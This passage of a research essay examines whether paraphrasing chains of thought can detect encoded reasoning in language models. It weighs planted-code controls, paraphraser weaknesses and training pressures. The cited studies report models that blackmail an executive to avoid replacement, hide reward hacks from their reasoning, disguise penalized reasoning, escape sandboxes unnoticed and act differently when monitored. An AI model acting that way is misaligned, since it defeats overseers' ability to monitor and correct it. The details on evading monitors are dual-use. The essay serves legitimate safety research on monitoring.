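Rewording still caused the most consistent drop of the seven interventions, probably because the paraphraser removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check", rather than because it removed a code. The models then continued in the same confident style. About 15% of sentences in the original chains expressed doubt, compared with 8% of those the models wrote after a reworded opening. Most of the models also wrote shorter chains, whereas a model that had to work out lost steps again would tend to write longer ones.

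Early interventions generally did more harm than late ones. If the same is true of rewording, that is the opposite of what we would expect if rewording destroyed a code in the text, because a later cut means more reworded text and less room to recover.

Other experiments suggest that models readily regenerate what an experimenter removes. *Thought Anchors* (2025) calls some sentences overdetermined, meaning that the model usually produces something similar when it generates that part of the chain again. When the researchers resampled a sentence that carried out a calculation, the replacement was usually another calculation.

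In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how hard it is to keep an idea out of a chain of thought. They gave four reasoning models a scenario in which an AI assistant faces replacement and can blackmail the executive responsible. They removed a sentence, let the model continue, and repeated this until the idea stopped coming back. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four removals, but plans were more persistent.

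Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains of thought had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that the model might have written at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Macar and colleagues think that foreign text triggers error correction. A paraphraser's text is also foreign, so a model might partly disregard a reworded passage and redo the reasoning. The comparison isn't exact, because their insertions introduced new ideas and a paraphrase keeps the old ones.

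Recovery can be added to Roger's formula. Let *r* be the share of the loss that the model makes up for:

Observed fall = E × b × (1 − r)

Suppose encoded reasoning supplies 20 points of a 50-point uplift and the paraphraser destroys all of it, but the model recovers 80% of those 20 points. Accuracy falls by 4 points. The experimenter would report that rewording removed 8% of the uplift, although encoded reasoning had supplied 40% of it.

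Cutting the chain later gives the model less chance to recover, but makes the reworded text more likely to state the answer already. Rewording the chain repeatedly while the model writes it avoids this trade-off and also disrupts any code the model starts to restore.

### When the chain holds the same fact twice

Redundancy can protect accuracy even if the model recovers nothing that the paraphrase removed. Suppose a model uses bullets to signal that a number is even, and two sentences later writes that the number is even. Removing the bullets would not lower accuracy. The null result would correctly suggest that the model doesn't need the bullets, since a human reader could find the same fact in the text.

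Two hidden copies of the same fact are more worrying. If the model stores the parity in both its list format and its capital letters, and rewording independently destroys each copy with a probability of 50%, the paraphraser destroys half the copies on average but removes the parity from only a quarter of the chains.

Information can also be spread over a whole chain. Macar and colleagues studied 40 exam questions on which a hint pushed a model toward a wrong answer, and selected chains that never mentioned the hint. They copied the opening of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the influence usually built up gradually rather than coming from one sentence. Removing any single sentence from a chain like this would probably change little.

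### Whether the task gives a reason to hide anything

Roger chose mathematics because chain of thought greatly improves accuracy on it, which he thought was true of surprisingly few domains, and because developers train heavily on it. He thought a model's chance of developing encoded reasoning on a task depends on how much reinforcement learning it gets on that task and how strongly that training favors a code, which could be more compact than English.

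A commenter doubted that training on mathematics encourages a model to encode its reasoning, since the model has no reason to hide its steps unless length is penalized. The commenter suggested studying cases where a developer penalizes certain thoughts. Roger agreed that a model trained against a strong monitor would have been more interesting to study. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* supports the commenter, since a simple text-matching monitor was enough to lead its model to disguise its reasoning.

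Another commenter asked about tasks where a model has conflicting goals. Roger asked for a good example where written reasoning also helps, but neither of them had one.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on SHADE-Arena, with its harmful side tasks, show why such examples are hard to find. Anthropic tried three settings:

| Setting | Side task completed without detection |
| --- | --- |
| No extended reasoning | 16% |
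| Extended reasoning that the monitor can read | 18% |
| A private scratchpad that the monitor can't read | 46% |

Reasoning that the monitor could read raised the score by only 2 points, so rewording it could hardly have lowered the score. Reasoning in the private scratchpad raised the score by 30 points, which would leave plenty of room for a fall, but a code would serve no purpose in text that nobody reads.

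The gap between 18% and 46% is some evidence that Opus 4.6 can't plan in coded language as well as it plans in private, since otherwise it should have done almost as well under observation. But it may not have tried. It was more discreet than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, mentioning the side task in its reasoning in 26% of cases, compared with 74%. Anthropic's paraphrase test on mathematics competition problems couldn't have detected that change.

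Accuracy on a harmless task depends only on information the task needs, so it can't reveal a hidden thought about something else, such as whether the user seems suspicious. Asking more questions of the same kind wouldn't help.

To detect such a thought, the experimenter has to measure something the thought would change, perhaps how often the model later takes a forbidden action. Macar and colleagues used an outcome of this kind when they had a small Qwen model screen résumés that differed only in the candidate's name. The model had to decide whether to recommend an interview, which had no correct answer, and they measured how often it did.

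### What a suitable task looks like

Written reasoning should raise accuracy on the task by tens of percentage points, and the experimenter should confirm this on the model being tested. Liu and colleagues chose three puzzles on which a model scored below 20% without a chain of thought and above 90% with one. On one of them, finding the largest island in a grid of ones and zeros, accuracy rose from 18% to 92.5%. But they measured these gains on a Qwen model and ran their experiments on OLMo models, whose gains may have been different.

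The effect of writing a chain of thought can differ greatly between models. On a programming benchmark, Kurtulush found that it raised one Qwen model's accuracy by 23.2 points and lowered a smaller one's by 28.7. Gains in mathematics were much more consistent, at 54 to 68 points across three models and two benchmarks, while gains on MMLU and ARC Challenge were between 0 and 4.6 points. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) similarly reports that writing a chain of thought raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 9% to 85% on grade-school mathematics but lowered it on movie recommendation.

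A benchmark with little overall uplift may still contain useful questions. Kurtulush cites a finding by Sprague and colleagues that 95% of the uplift on MMLU came from questions with an equals sign in either the question or the response. An experimenter could select questions like these in advance. Numerical answers also help, because lucky guesses among four options raise no-CoT accuracy and shrink the uplift.

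Tasks with adjustable difficulty will stay useful for these tests longer. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and recommends that developers track how much their models can do without written reasoning. As that ability grows, written reasoning improves accuracy less on a fixed set of questions. Lanham and colleagues used addition problems with 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, and written reasoning changed the answer more often on the harder ones. An experimenter can keep adding numbers until the model needs written reasoning again.

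The steps should also depend on one another, and each intermediate value should be hard to recompute and appear only once. Otherwise the model can too easily make up for whatever the paraphrase removes.

Testing for concealment requires a hidden goal that itself takes a lot of written reasoning. OpenAI's test of Astra with secret mathematics problems comes close to meeting this requirement. A paraphrase test in that setting should measure accuracy on the secret problems, because the programming score could stay the same even if rewording destroyed all the hidden mathematics.

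## Whether the test would find a code known to be there

One way to learn how often a paraphrase test misses a code is to run it on a positive control, a model known to use a code. If accuracy doesn't fall when the paraphraser rewords that model's text, the test can miss a code, and a null result on any other model is much weaker evidence that it doesn't use one. A negative control, which is known to contain no code, shows how much accuracy changes for ordinary reasons, such as a clumsy paraphrase.

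The two controls replace guesses with measurements. The critics' example assumed a 28% chance of detecting real encoding, so a null result lowered the probability of encoding only from 10% to about 8%. A test that caught 90% of planted codes, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, would lower it from 10% to 1.2%, provided that the suspected code resembles the planted ones. Establishing such a detection rate takes many planted codes, because even a test that caught ten out of ten could plausibly have a true rate as low as 74%.

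### A code planted in GPT-3.5

Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to tell users what they wanted to hear on political questions. Each user's biography revealed their politics only indirectly, by stating their birth year and whether they liked the president elected when they were a certain age. To please the user, the model had to work out the election year, recall who won, and infer whether the user was liberal or conservative.

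Models trained to answer immediately agreed with the user 54% of the time. Roger and Greenblatt then trained models to begin their replies with one of 18 ordinary-sounding sentences, each standing for a different election. After writing its opening sentence, the model could use the election that sentence stood for to choose its answer. Agreement rose to about 80%, averaged over six training runs, although the replies contained no visible reasoning about the user.

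As a negative control, another model was trained to begin with one of the same 18 sentences, chosen at random. It did no better than the models that answered immediately. The gain therefore came from the match between sentence and election, not from the extra tokens or the thoughtful tone of the openings.

In two of the six runs, the model didn't learn to use the code accurately. If those two stayed at 54%, the other four must have averaged about 93%. A failed run makes a misleading positive control because rewording can't hurt a model that isn't using the code. The experimenter could wrongly conclude that the paraphraser had left the code intact.

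A successful run could calibrate a paraphrase test as follows:

1. The model writes its opening sentence and stops.
2. The paraphraser rewords the sentence without seeing the biography or the question.
3. The model answers from the reworded opening.
4. The experimenter measures agreement with the user, A.

With the published averages, the share of the code that rewording breaks is

b = (80 − A) / (80 − 54)

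If agreement falls to 67%, rewording has broken half of the code. This would replace Roger's judgment of *b* with a measurement, at least for this code and paraphraser. But the 54% comes from models that never relied on an opening, and a model that relies on one might score lower than that when the opening is garbled. The experimenter should therefore also swap in random openings and measure how far agreement falls in the model that learned the code.

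Roger and Greenblatt tested their paraphrasers on other codes instead. One similar code used 16 openings that each stood for a message. A separate program decoded it by matching the text to the closest opening, so the test shows whether the message survived rewording, but not whether a model would have answered worse without it.

### Paraphrasers tested on other planted codes

The loan experiment by Anwar and colleagues comes closer, because a trained model had to make decisions from the reworded text. If the model relied entirely on the code, its decisions would be right half the time without the code, so each percentage point of accuracy below 100% would mean that 2% of the code was lost. The table applies this rule to their results with the Roger-style prompt.

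| Planted code | Accuracy, Roger-style prompt | Share of code broken | Accuracy, aggressive prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital or small letters in headings | 100% | 0% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 8% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 32% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | 50% | 100% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or invented risk categories | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Favorable or unfavorable reading of the same facts | 100% | 0% | 100% |

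The second row is almost the same as the earlier example of a model that stores parity in its list format, and about 92% of that code survived. Roger assumed that rewording breaks at least 20% of a surface code. Here, rewording broke an average of 35% across the four surface codes, but well below 20% for two of them. These figures don't refute his assumption, because his paraphraser was a Claude model working on mathematics and this one was a Qwen model working on loan summaries. But they show that *b* can vary from 0% to 100% with the same prompt, depending on the code.

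The 38% accuracy in the third row is worse than guessing. Reversing every decision would give 62%, so the aggressively paraphrased text still held some information about the correct decision. The original model would seem to have lost its code, but a new model trained on the reworded text could learn the reversed version. Anwar and colleagues tested only the model that had learned the original code, so the retraining design needs its own positive control, in which the experimenter trains new copies on original and reworded text from a model with a planted code.

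Their experiment also separated writing the summary from making the decision, so the code carried a message but the model did not use it to reason. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* finds that models learn to hide messages more easily than they learn to reason in code, so a test of encoded reasoning should include a planted code that the model reasons with.

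Liu and colleagues planted codes of this kind. They trained OLMo models on 5,000 chains for each of three puzzles, after replacing the numbers and key terms according to a fixed codebook. As a negative control, they trained models on the same chains in ordinary words. The average paraphrase score was −0.048 when GPT-4o mini reworded the coded chains and −0.037 when Gemini 2.0 Flash did. The scores were negative, as they should be for encoded reasoning, but very small. If the model originally gave its answer a probability of 90%, a score of −0.048 means the probability fell to 89%.

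Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the metric needs many chains to detect the code. Detecting it with an accuracy test would be harder still, because detecting a 1-point fall takes about 7,800 questions if 10% of answers flip. Such a test could easily give a null result on a model trained to encode its reasoning. On the island puzzle, the signal also weakened later in training.

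Part of the weakness may come from the design. Liu and colleagues reworded the whole chain, which may already state the answer. Their prompt also gave the model the full codebook, and a model that had developed its own code would not have that help.

Roger's retraining experiment had no planted code. The copies that were trained on empty chains or on counting did poorly, so the setup can detect the loss of all reasoning, but this doesn't show that it can detect the loss of a code.

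### Changes in accuracy that don't involve a code

A negative control matters because rewording a chain of thought changes other things besides any code it might contain. For example, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* reports a drop after rewording. It tested nine models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems.

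The likely reason is that rewording removed expressions of doubt, which appeared in only 6.8% of sentences in the reworded openings, less than half the usual share. Seven of the nine models then wrote 22% to 62% less than before. The comparison with other interventions is somewhat unfair to rewording, because the paraphraser changed every step up to the cut, while the other interventions changed or added only one.

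On the logic problems, the researchers tried adding the word "Wait" after the reworded opening. They scored each model by the share of problems it solved in at least five of eight attempts.

| Share of the chain reworded | Gain from adding "Wait", in points |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 3.0 |
| 30% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.5 |
| 70% | 0.2 |
| 90% | 0.2 |

"Wait" can't restore information that the paraphraser removed, so these gains suggest that the confident style caused some of the damage. The evidence isn't conclusive, because "Wait" also prompts the model to check its work, and the model could recalculate a lost hidden value while checking.

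The researchers chose these problems because all nine models had solved them, so some failures would appear on a second attempt even without rewording. A model with a 70% chance of solving a problem would solve it fewer than five times in eight about 19% of the time. The selection also hides any benefit from rewording, since a paraphrase can't correct an answer that was already right, so a paraphrase test should include questions that the model gets wrong.

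Formatting can lower accuracy too, as the 7% drop from Roger's tagged blocks showed. Suppose accuracy is 80% in an ordinary run, 73% with tags and the original words, and 73% with tags and reworded text. The tags caused the whole loss, since rewording the tagged text didn't lower accuracy any further. Someone who compared only the first and last figures might wrongly conclude that rewording had destroyed something valuable.

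Roger suggested removing this effect by first training the model on tagged chains in their original words. He also considered training it on a mixture of original and reworded blocks to make reworded text familiar, but the model might then learn the reworded version of any code.

### When a gain hides the loss of a code

Rewording can also help a model, for example by correcting an arithmetic error or removing a confusing digression. If it also destroys a useful code, the two effects can cancel out.

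Suppose a model answers 1,200 of 1,500 questions correctly. Rewording its chain of thought removes a code, and 60 correct answers become wrong. The rewording also makes the text clearer, which corrects 60 other answers. Accuracy is 80% before and after, although the code added 4 percentage points. Asking more questions would narrow the confidence interval around zero and make the false conclusion that there was no code look more convincing.

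The experimenter could detect the problem by counting changed answers. If 10% of answers flip between two runs with identical wording, the experimenter should expect about 150 changes by chance. Rewording would add 120, bringing the total to about 270, far more than chance would explain. This would show that rewording had an effect, but not whether a code was involved.

Anwar and colleagues saw partial cancellation in their negative control. They reworded 2,000 loan summaries that contained no code and gave them to a model that had never learned one. With the aggressive prompt, overall accuracy fell from 69% to 66%. Accuracy on applications that should have been accepted rose from 71% to 74%, while accuracy on those that should have been rejected fell from 67% to 59%. The paraphraser had replaced exact figures with vague phrases and lost details that counted against the applicants, so the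 model accepted more applications.

Rewording can damage the content of a text as well as remove a code. Comparing a model that knew the code with one that didn't helps separate these effects, because damage to the content should affect both models, but losing the code should hurt only the first. For the list-format code, the first model's advantage was 34 points before rewording, 29 after the Roger-style prompt and 8 after the aggressive one.

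In the invented example, rewording would add 4 points for a model without the code and nothing for the model with it, and the difference between these changes is the missing 4 points. This difference has a larger standard error than either change alone, so the minimum detectable effect on 1,500 questions rises from 2.3 points to about 3.2 if 10% of answers flip. The method also assumes that clearer text helps both models equally, which is hard to guarantee unless they are otherwise very similar.

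The same comparison can reveal when a paraphraser translates a code into plain language. Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to do this on the coin-flip task, using chains that contained codewords for heads and tails. They rewarded it for making the text more useful to a model that couldn't interpret the codewords, and penalized it if the coded model's answer changed. The coded model kept its advantage from the text, and the other model's advantage rose to nearly the same level. An accuracy test on the coded model alone would have given a null result, even though its original chains contained a code.

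### Removing a code gradually

An experimenter who rewords different fractions of the chain, instead of only comparing the original with a fully reworded version, gets a curve rather than a single number. Different causes should produce different curves. In these invented examples, the model is 80% accurate before any rewording.

| Share reworded | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
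| No effect | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Unfamiliar style costs 4 points immediately | 80 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Code worth 10 points disappears gradually | 80 | 77.5 | 75 | 72.5 | 70 |
| The same code disappears, but clearer text adds 5 points immediately | 80 | 82.5 | 80 | 77.5 | 75 |

For the case in the last row, an experimenter who reworded exactly half of each chain would find no change. The full curve rises and then falls, which shows that something is wrong with that null result.

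Lanham and colleagues plotted such curves separately for chains of different lengths and found little change. Written reasoning added 15 points on algebra, so for that task the result is evidence against a surface code that supplied most of the gain and disappeared gradually. It is weaker evidence against a code that the model could restore in the text it still had to write.

Deleting words at random is another graded test. Suppose a code works only if ten particular words are all present. Deleting 5% of the words leaves the code intact about 60% of the time, while deleting 20% does so only about 11% of the time. Deletion also damages plain reasoning, so the test needs to compare its effect on original chains with its effect on reworded ones. If rewording has already destroyed the code, deletion should harm the original chains more.

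Roger's deletions revealed no such difference, but his weaker base model may have been unable to learn a code that the stronger model used. Planting a code that this base model could learn would have shown whether the comparison could detect one.

### Changing one stored value

An experimenter who knows the code can run a more precise test by changing a single stored value. A model that uses the value should then make a predictable mistake, whereas a clumsy paraphrase would cause less specific errors.

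In the coin-flip test from *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, forcing the first value lowered accuracy from 98% to about 55%. If the forced value was wrong on half of the 320 problems, the model must have answered only about 13% of those correctly, so the error usually carried through to the answer. The experimenters also read the chains and found that the model continued from the false value as if it were a real earlier step.

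This test can confirm that a planted code works before the paraphrase test begins, but it can't search for an unknown one. It would have identified the two failed runs in the GPT-3.5 experiment, since changing the opening would have had little effect on their answers.

For a model with no known code, the experimenter can change a visible value instead. When Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into chains of thought and let the model continue, the answer changed roughly half the time on the algebra problems but only about 7% of the time on the easier set of school science questions. If the answer follows the mistake, the model is using the plain meaning of the text. If it doesn't, the model may have corrected the mistake, worked out the answer in its activations, or relied on a hidden copy of the original value.

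### Controls that would make a null result informative

An experimenter could combine these checks as follows:

| Control | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Run the original chains twice | How many answers change by chance |
| Add the same interruptions and tags but keep the original words | The effect of the procedure without rewording |
| Reword chains from a similar model that has no code | Ordinary harm or benefit from rewording |
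| Remove the written reasoning | How far accuracy could fall |
| Reword chains with several planted surface codes | How often the test finds a code it should find |
| Reword chains with a planted content-level code | Whether the test can find codes in the content at all |
| Change a value stored in each planted code | Whether the model really uses that code |

The experimenter should use the same paraphraser, prompt and analysis for the controls as for the model under investigation. If the experimenter adjusts the prompt until it removes the planted codes, they should keep other codes back for a final check, because the prompt may work only on the ones used to develop it. Measuring how much the wording changed doesn't replace this check, since a code can survive extensive rewording. The controls should also include some codes that models learned during reinforcement learning, since these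 may be easier to break than codes taught from examples.

The planted codes should also vary in how much they add to accuracy. The GPT-3.5 code added 26 points, and a test that finds it might still miss a code that adds 3 points. The experimenter can create weaker versions by mixing replies from the coded model with replies from a model without the code.

Suppose rewording destroys half of the GPT-3.5 code and the test can detect a fall of 2.3 points 80% of the time. If the code appears in every reply, agreement falls by 13 points. If it appears in a fifth of the replies, agreement falls by 2.6 points, which the test would usually detect. If it appears in a tenth, agreement falls by 1.3 points, which the test would usually miss. The experimenter could then report that the test usually finds codes of this kind if they raise agreement by about 5 points, but not if they raise it by 2 or 3.

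## Whether a null result carries over to models trained under stronger pressure

A paraphrase test examines one model, often an unfinished version of it, but the people who use the result usually care about a later model. A laboratory may be halfway through training the successor by the time it has tested the earlier model with proper controls. Applying the result to the successor assumes that the two models have similar incentives and ability to encode their reasoning, and that their architectures depend on written text to a similar degree.

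A more capable model can learn hidden reasoning when a weaker one does not, even under the same incentive. In an experiment from *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, two Qwen models had to track a hidden value through nine steps while packing a set of items, the visible task that had made hidden reasoning easy for GPT-5.5. The prompt described a way to record the value in the visible answer, but the reward depended only on the final value. The 35-billion-parameter model stayed at chance, while the 397-billion-parameter model reached 100% accuracy by step 30 of training. The larger model's hidden record of the intermediate values also became fully accurate. A paraphrase test on the smaller model would have correctly given a null result, but that result would have been a bad guide to the larger model.

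A standard transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory for any long enough series of steps (*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025). Looped models and models that can complete long tasks without a chain of thought need that memory less, so the same null result covers a smaller part of their reasoning.

### Pressures the tested models had met

The Claude 3.7 Sonnet checkpoint that Roger tested was trained under only mild pressure to keep its reasoning short, so his null result is weak evidence about a model trained under pressure to reach the same answers with a tenth of the text.

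Shortening chains can also make a model harder to monitor without producing any hidden code. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) work with three kinds of hard-to-monitor model, one of which became so because its chains were compressed. A compressed chain may leave out steps that the model can do in its activations, so strong length pressure could make a chain much less useful to a reader while the paraphrase test kept giving null results.

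Penalizing disapproved reasoning is the training pressure most likely to produce concealment, and also the one we can be least sure the tested models faced. Anthropic says that it doesn't directly reward its models for making their reasoning look a certain way. But Chen, McCarthy and colleagues guess in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* that earlier Claude models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have been exceptions, which might explain why that model was unusually good at following instructions about its own reasoning. If they are right, Roger's null result could come from a model trained under some pressure to hide its steps, which would make the result more valuable than it looks. Roger tested an early checkpoint, though, which might not have reached that part of the training.

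Developers can also apply this pressure by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had unintentionally graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. It investigated and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have substantially affected how well people could monitor those models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. A developer's policy against grading chains is therefore evidence, but not proof, that a model's chains weren't graded.

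All three Claude checkpoints had been through a lot of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so their null results are most informative about that kind of pressure, though later models may get far more of it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) cites evidence that what a model learns from reinforcement learning on mathematics carries over to other subjects better than what it learns from imitating examples, but unevenly. A code that arose in mathematics might therefore turn up elsewhere, and a mathematics test might miss a code that arose in other work.

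Training on model-written text differs from the other pressures because it needn't reward encoding. A model trained on another model's chains could learn a code by imitation, just as retrained copies pick up habits of style, whereas a model trained only on human text would have to invent one. None of the published paraphrase tests isolates this effect. The retraining design trains its copies on model-written chains, but it measures only what those chains contain, not what the original model absorbed from its own training text.

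### Evidence that pressure changes what models write

*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (NeurIPS 2025) is the clearest demonstration of a penalty producing a code. Models penalized for using certain words in their reasoning learned to use substitutes, and also replaced related words that training had never penalized. The coin-flip results described earlier come from the same study and show that the models relied on the substitutes to reach their answers.

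The generalization matters as much as the substitution, because it means that a developer can't tell how far a code extends by looking at what was penalized. However, *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* points out that the finding is limited, because the models avoided the flagged words but didn't disguise their reasoning as reasoning about something else.

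Google saw a different response to pressure. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. The training put direct pressure on the model's reasoning, and the model also learned some reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded to score well). Signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so reinforcement learning alone probably didn't cause the drop in mentions.

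A paraphrase test would probably miss this change, because the model left the hacks out of its reasoning instead of putting them in code.

Models can also become harder to monitor when nobody penalizes their reasoning. In November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al.), which examined how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes in its chain of thought, an ability called CoT controllability.

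| Change in how developers build the model | Effect that OpenAI found |
| --- | --- |
| A base model with lower perplexity | Better reasoning without text |
| Some changes in architecture | Better reasoning without text |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the chain |
| Training on model-generated data | Can increase control over the chain |

Pachocki and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains as developers scale them up. A null result covers less of a model's thinking when the model reasons better without text. A model that controls its text better has one of the skills it would need to write its reasoning in code, so a null result from a less capable predecessor is a less reliable guide to its behavior. A developer could follow a strict rule against grading chains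 and still have both problems, since every change in the table is an ordinary way to improve a model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from its own tests of unreleased models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published on December 2, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

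According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found a further rise in what GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. It also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still have trouble keeping this up when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. AISI limits this finding to explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

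AISI also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are restricted environments, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. The Claude Mythos 5.2 model it tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. In the weakest sandbox, the model refused in 64% of episodes. When it did try to escape, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all episodes.

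The sandbox result is relevant because monitors that see only actions now miss more, so safety depends more on readable reasoning. It isn't evidence of encoded reasoning, because the monitor never read the chains of thought. 凤凰网 also reports that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether someone was monitoring them. If a model can tell a paraphrase test from ordinary work, a null result may not carry over even to the same model in use.

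### Evidence that a useful code is hard to learn

In March 2026, OpenAI gave a more optimistic view in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which describes more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain keywords. Across 13 reasoning models, the share of chains that followed the instruction ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. The conference version of the study, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, gives the example of a genetics problem that the model must reason about without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions of this kind only 5% of the time.

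Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly. An automated search for better prompts raised compliance with the instructions used in the search, but helped much less with new kinds of instructions. A model that can't avoid one word while working through a problem seems unlikely to keep up a private code for that long, at least on purpose.

The qualification matters because training could build up a code from chance correlations between wording and success, without the model adopting it on purpose, as in the forum essay discussed earlier. Low controllability is good evidence against codes that a model adopts deliberately, but weaker evidence against codes that training builds up, because nobody has to instruct the model to follow them.

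OpenAI also found that control decreased when models reasoned for longer, which fits AISI's later result on very long chains. This suggests that a strict length penalty could be worse than it first appears, because it would reward the model for compressing its reasoning, and the shorter chain would also be easier to control.

The effect of reinforcement learning is less clear. In the March study, a small OLMo model's controllability fell by more than a factor of ten as it trained on mathematics. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. These findings needn't conflict, since the first is about one small model and the second is only that an increase is possible. But together they mean that nobody can predict from the amount of reinforcement learning alone whether the next model's controllability will be higher or lower.

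The March figures also didn't hold for every model of the period. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control over its chain of thought than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet. Anyone who assumed that all leading models were alike in this respect would have been wrong about a model already in use.

The other reassuring result, from September, is that hidden reasoning is harder to learn than hidden messaging. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* reports that six models from four families, given supervised training on correct examples, needed 2.4 to 20 times as many steps to learn hidden reasoning as to learn hidden messaging. Those figures exclude several combinations of model and task in which the model never learned hidden reasoning within the training budget.

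When the researchers let a model devise its own method during reinforcement learning, it learned messaging and openly illegible reasoning quickly, but its hidden reasoning leveled off just above chance. Ordinary training would usually be a harder setting than supervised training, because nobody supplies a method or correct examples.

The packing task, which involves many arbitrary choices, was again the exception. When rewarded for each recorded value, the smaller Qwen model went from chance to 100% within about twenty training steps.

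### How far the reassurance extends

How much the September result helps depends on the pressure the next model is trained under. It shows that models have great difficulty disguising their reasoning as something innocent. A monitor that punishes suspicious text would reward such disguise. A length penalty would only reward short reasoning, which a model could achieve with an illegible shorthand. The same Qwen model learned to reason in an openly illegible format almost immediately. However, a person reading the chains would probably notice such a shorthand before anyone ran a paraphrase test.

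The length of the training run also matters. Needing twenty times as many steps is a serious obstacle in an experiment that lasts hundreds of steps, but it may be a minor one for a developer that trains for much longer, if the training rewards partial success. If the model gets no reward until the whole code works, extra steps may not help. They didn't help the smaller Qwen model when only the final answer earned a reward.

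The study lists three possible reasons why nobody has yet observed disguised reasoning in a production model: training has put little direct pressure on models to develop it, models have too little control over their chains, or the skill is hard to learn. A null result on a current model fits all three, but each has different implications for the next model. If a lack of pressure has prevented a code, a single change in training could undo the null result. If limited control is the reason, the findings from November and December suggest that this protection is weakening. The difficulty of the skill looks like the most durable protection, though even this difficulty had disappeared on a convenient task.

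On balance, the evidence supports extending the null result to a model with similar training, the same architecture and only slightly more ability. It would be surprising if such a model's mathematical reasoning depended much on information encoded in its exact wording. The evidence doesn't support extending the result to a model trained against a monitor, or to one under a much tighter length limit, because nobody has shown that the tested models faced comparable pressure.

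### Why a null result under pressure supports more

If a model has no reason to encode its reasoning, we should expect a null result whether or not such models would encode it under pressure, so the result is almost no evidence either way. Testing a model trained under strong pressure is more informative, because that model would probably have a code if pressure produces them.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. The hypothesis is that a strict length penalty leads models of a certain type to develop a useful code, and its starting probability is 30%. If the hypothesis is true, a model trained under that penalty has a 60% chance of having a code, and one trained without the penalty has a 5% chance. If it is false, neither model has a code. The test detects 80% of codes and gives a false alarm 5% of the time.

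1. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of a null result on the pressed model is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.50.
2. For the model without the penalty, it is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.91.
3. If the hypothesis is false, the chance is 0.95 for both.

| Evidence | Probability that the penalty produces codes |
| --- | --- |
| None | 30% |
| One null result, model without the penalty | 29% |
| Three null results, models without the penalty | 28% |
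| One null result, pressed model | 18% |
| Three null results, pressed models | 6% |

Null results on three models that were not trained under pressure to encode information in their chain of thought are weaker evidence here than a null result on one model that was. The rows with three results count each model as independent evidence, which would be optimistic for models from a single developer.

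An experimenter can produce such evidence by training a copy of a model under a stricter penalty than the developer plans to use, then running the paraphrase test on it. The experimenter can also test models that researchers have already degraded on purpose. Bakker and Anwar have models whose chains became less monitorable through compression and through training against a monitor. *Monitoring monitorability* also uses simple models trained to obfuscate their reasoning, and its evaluations could detect them.

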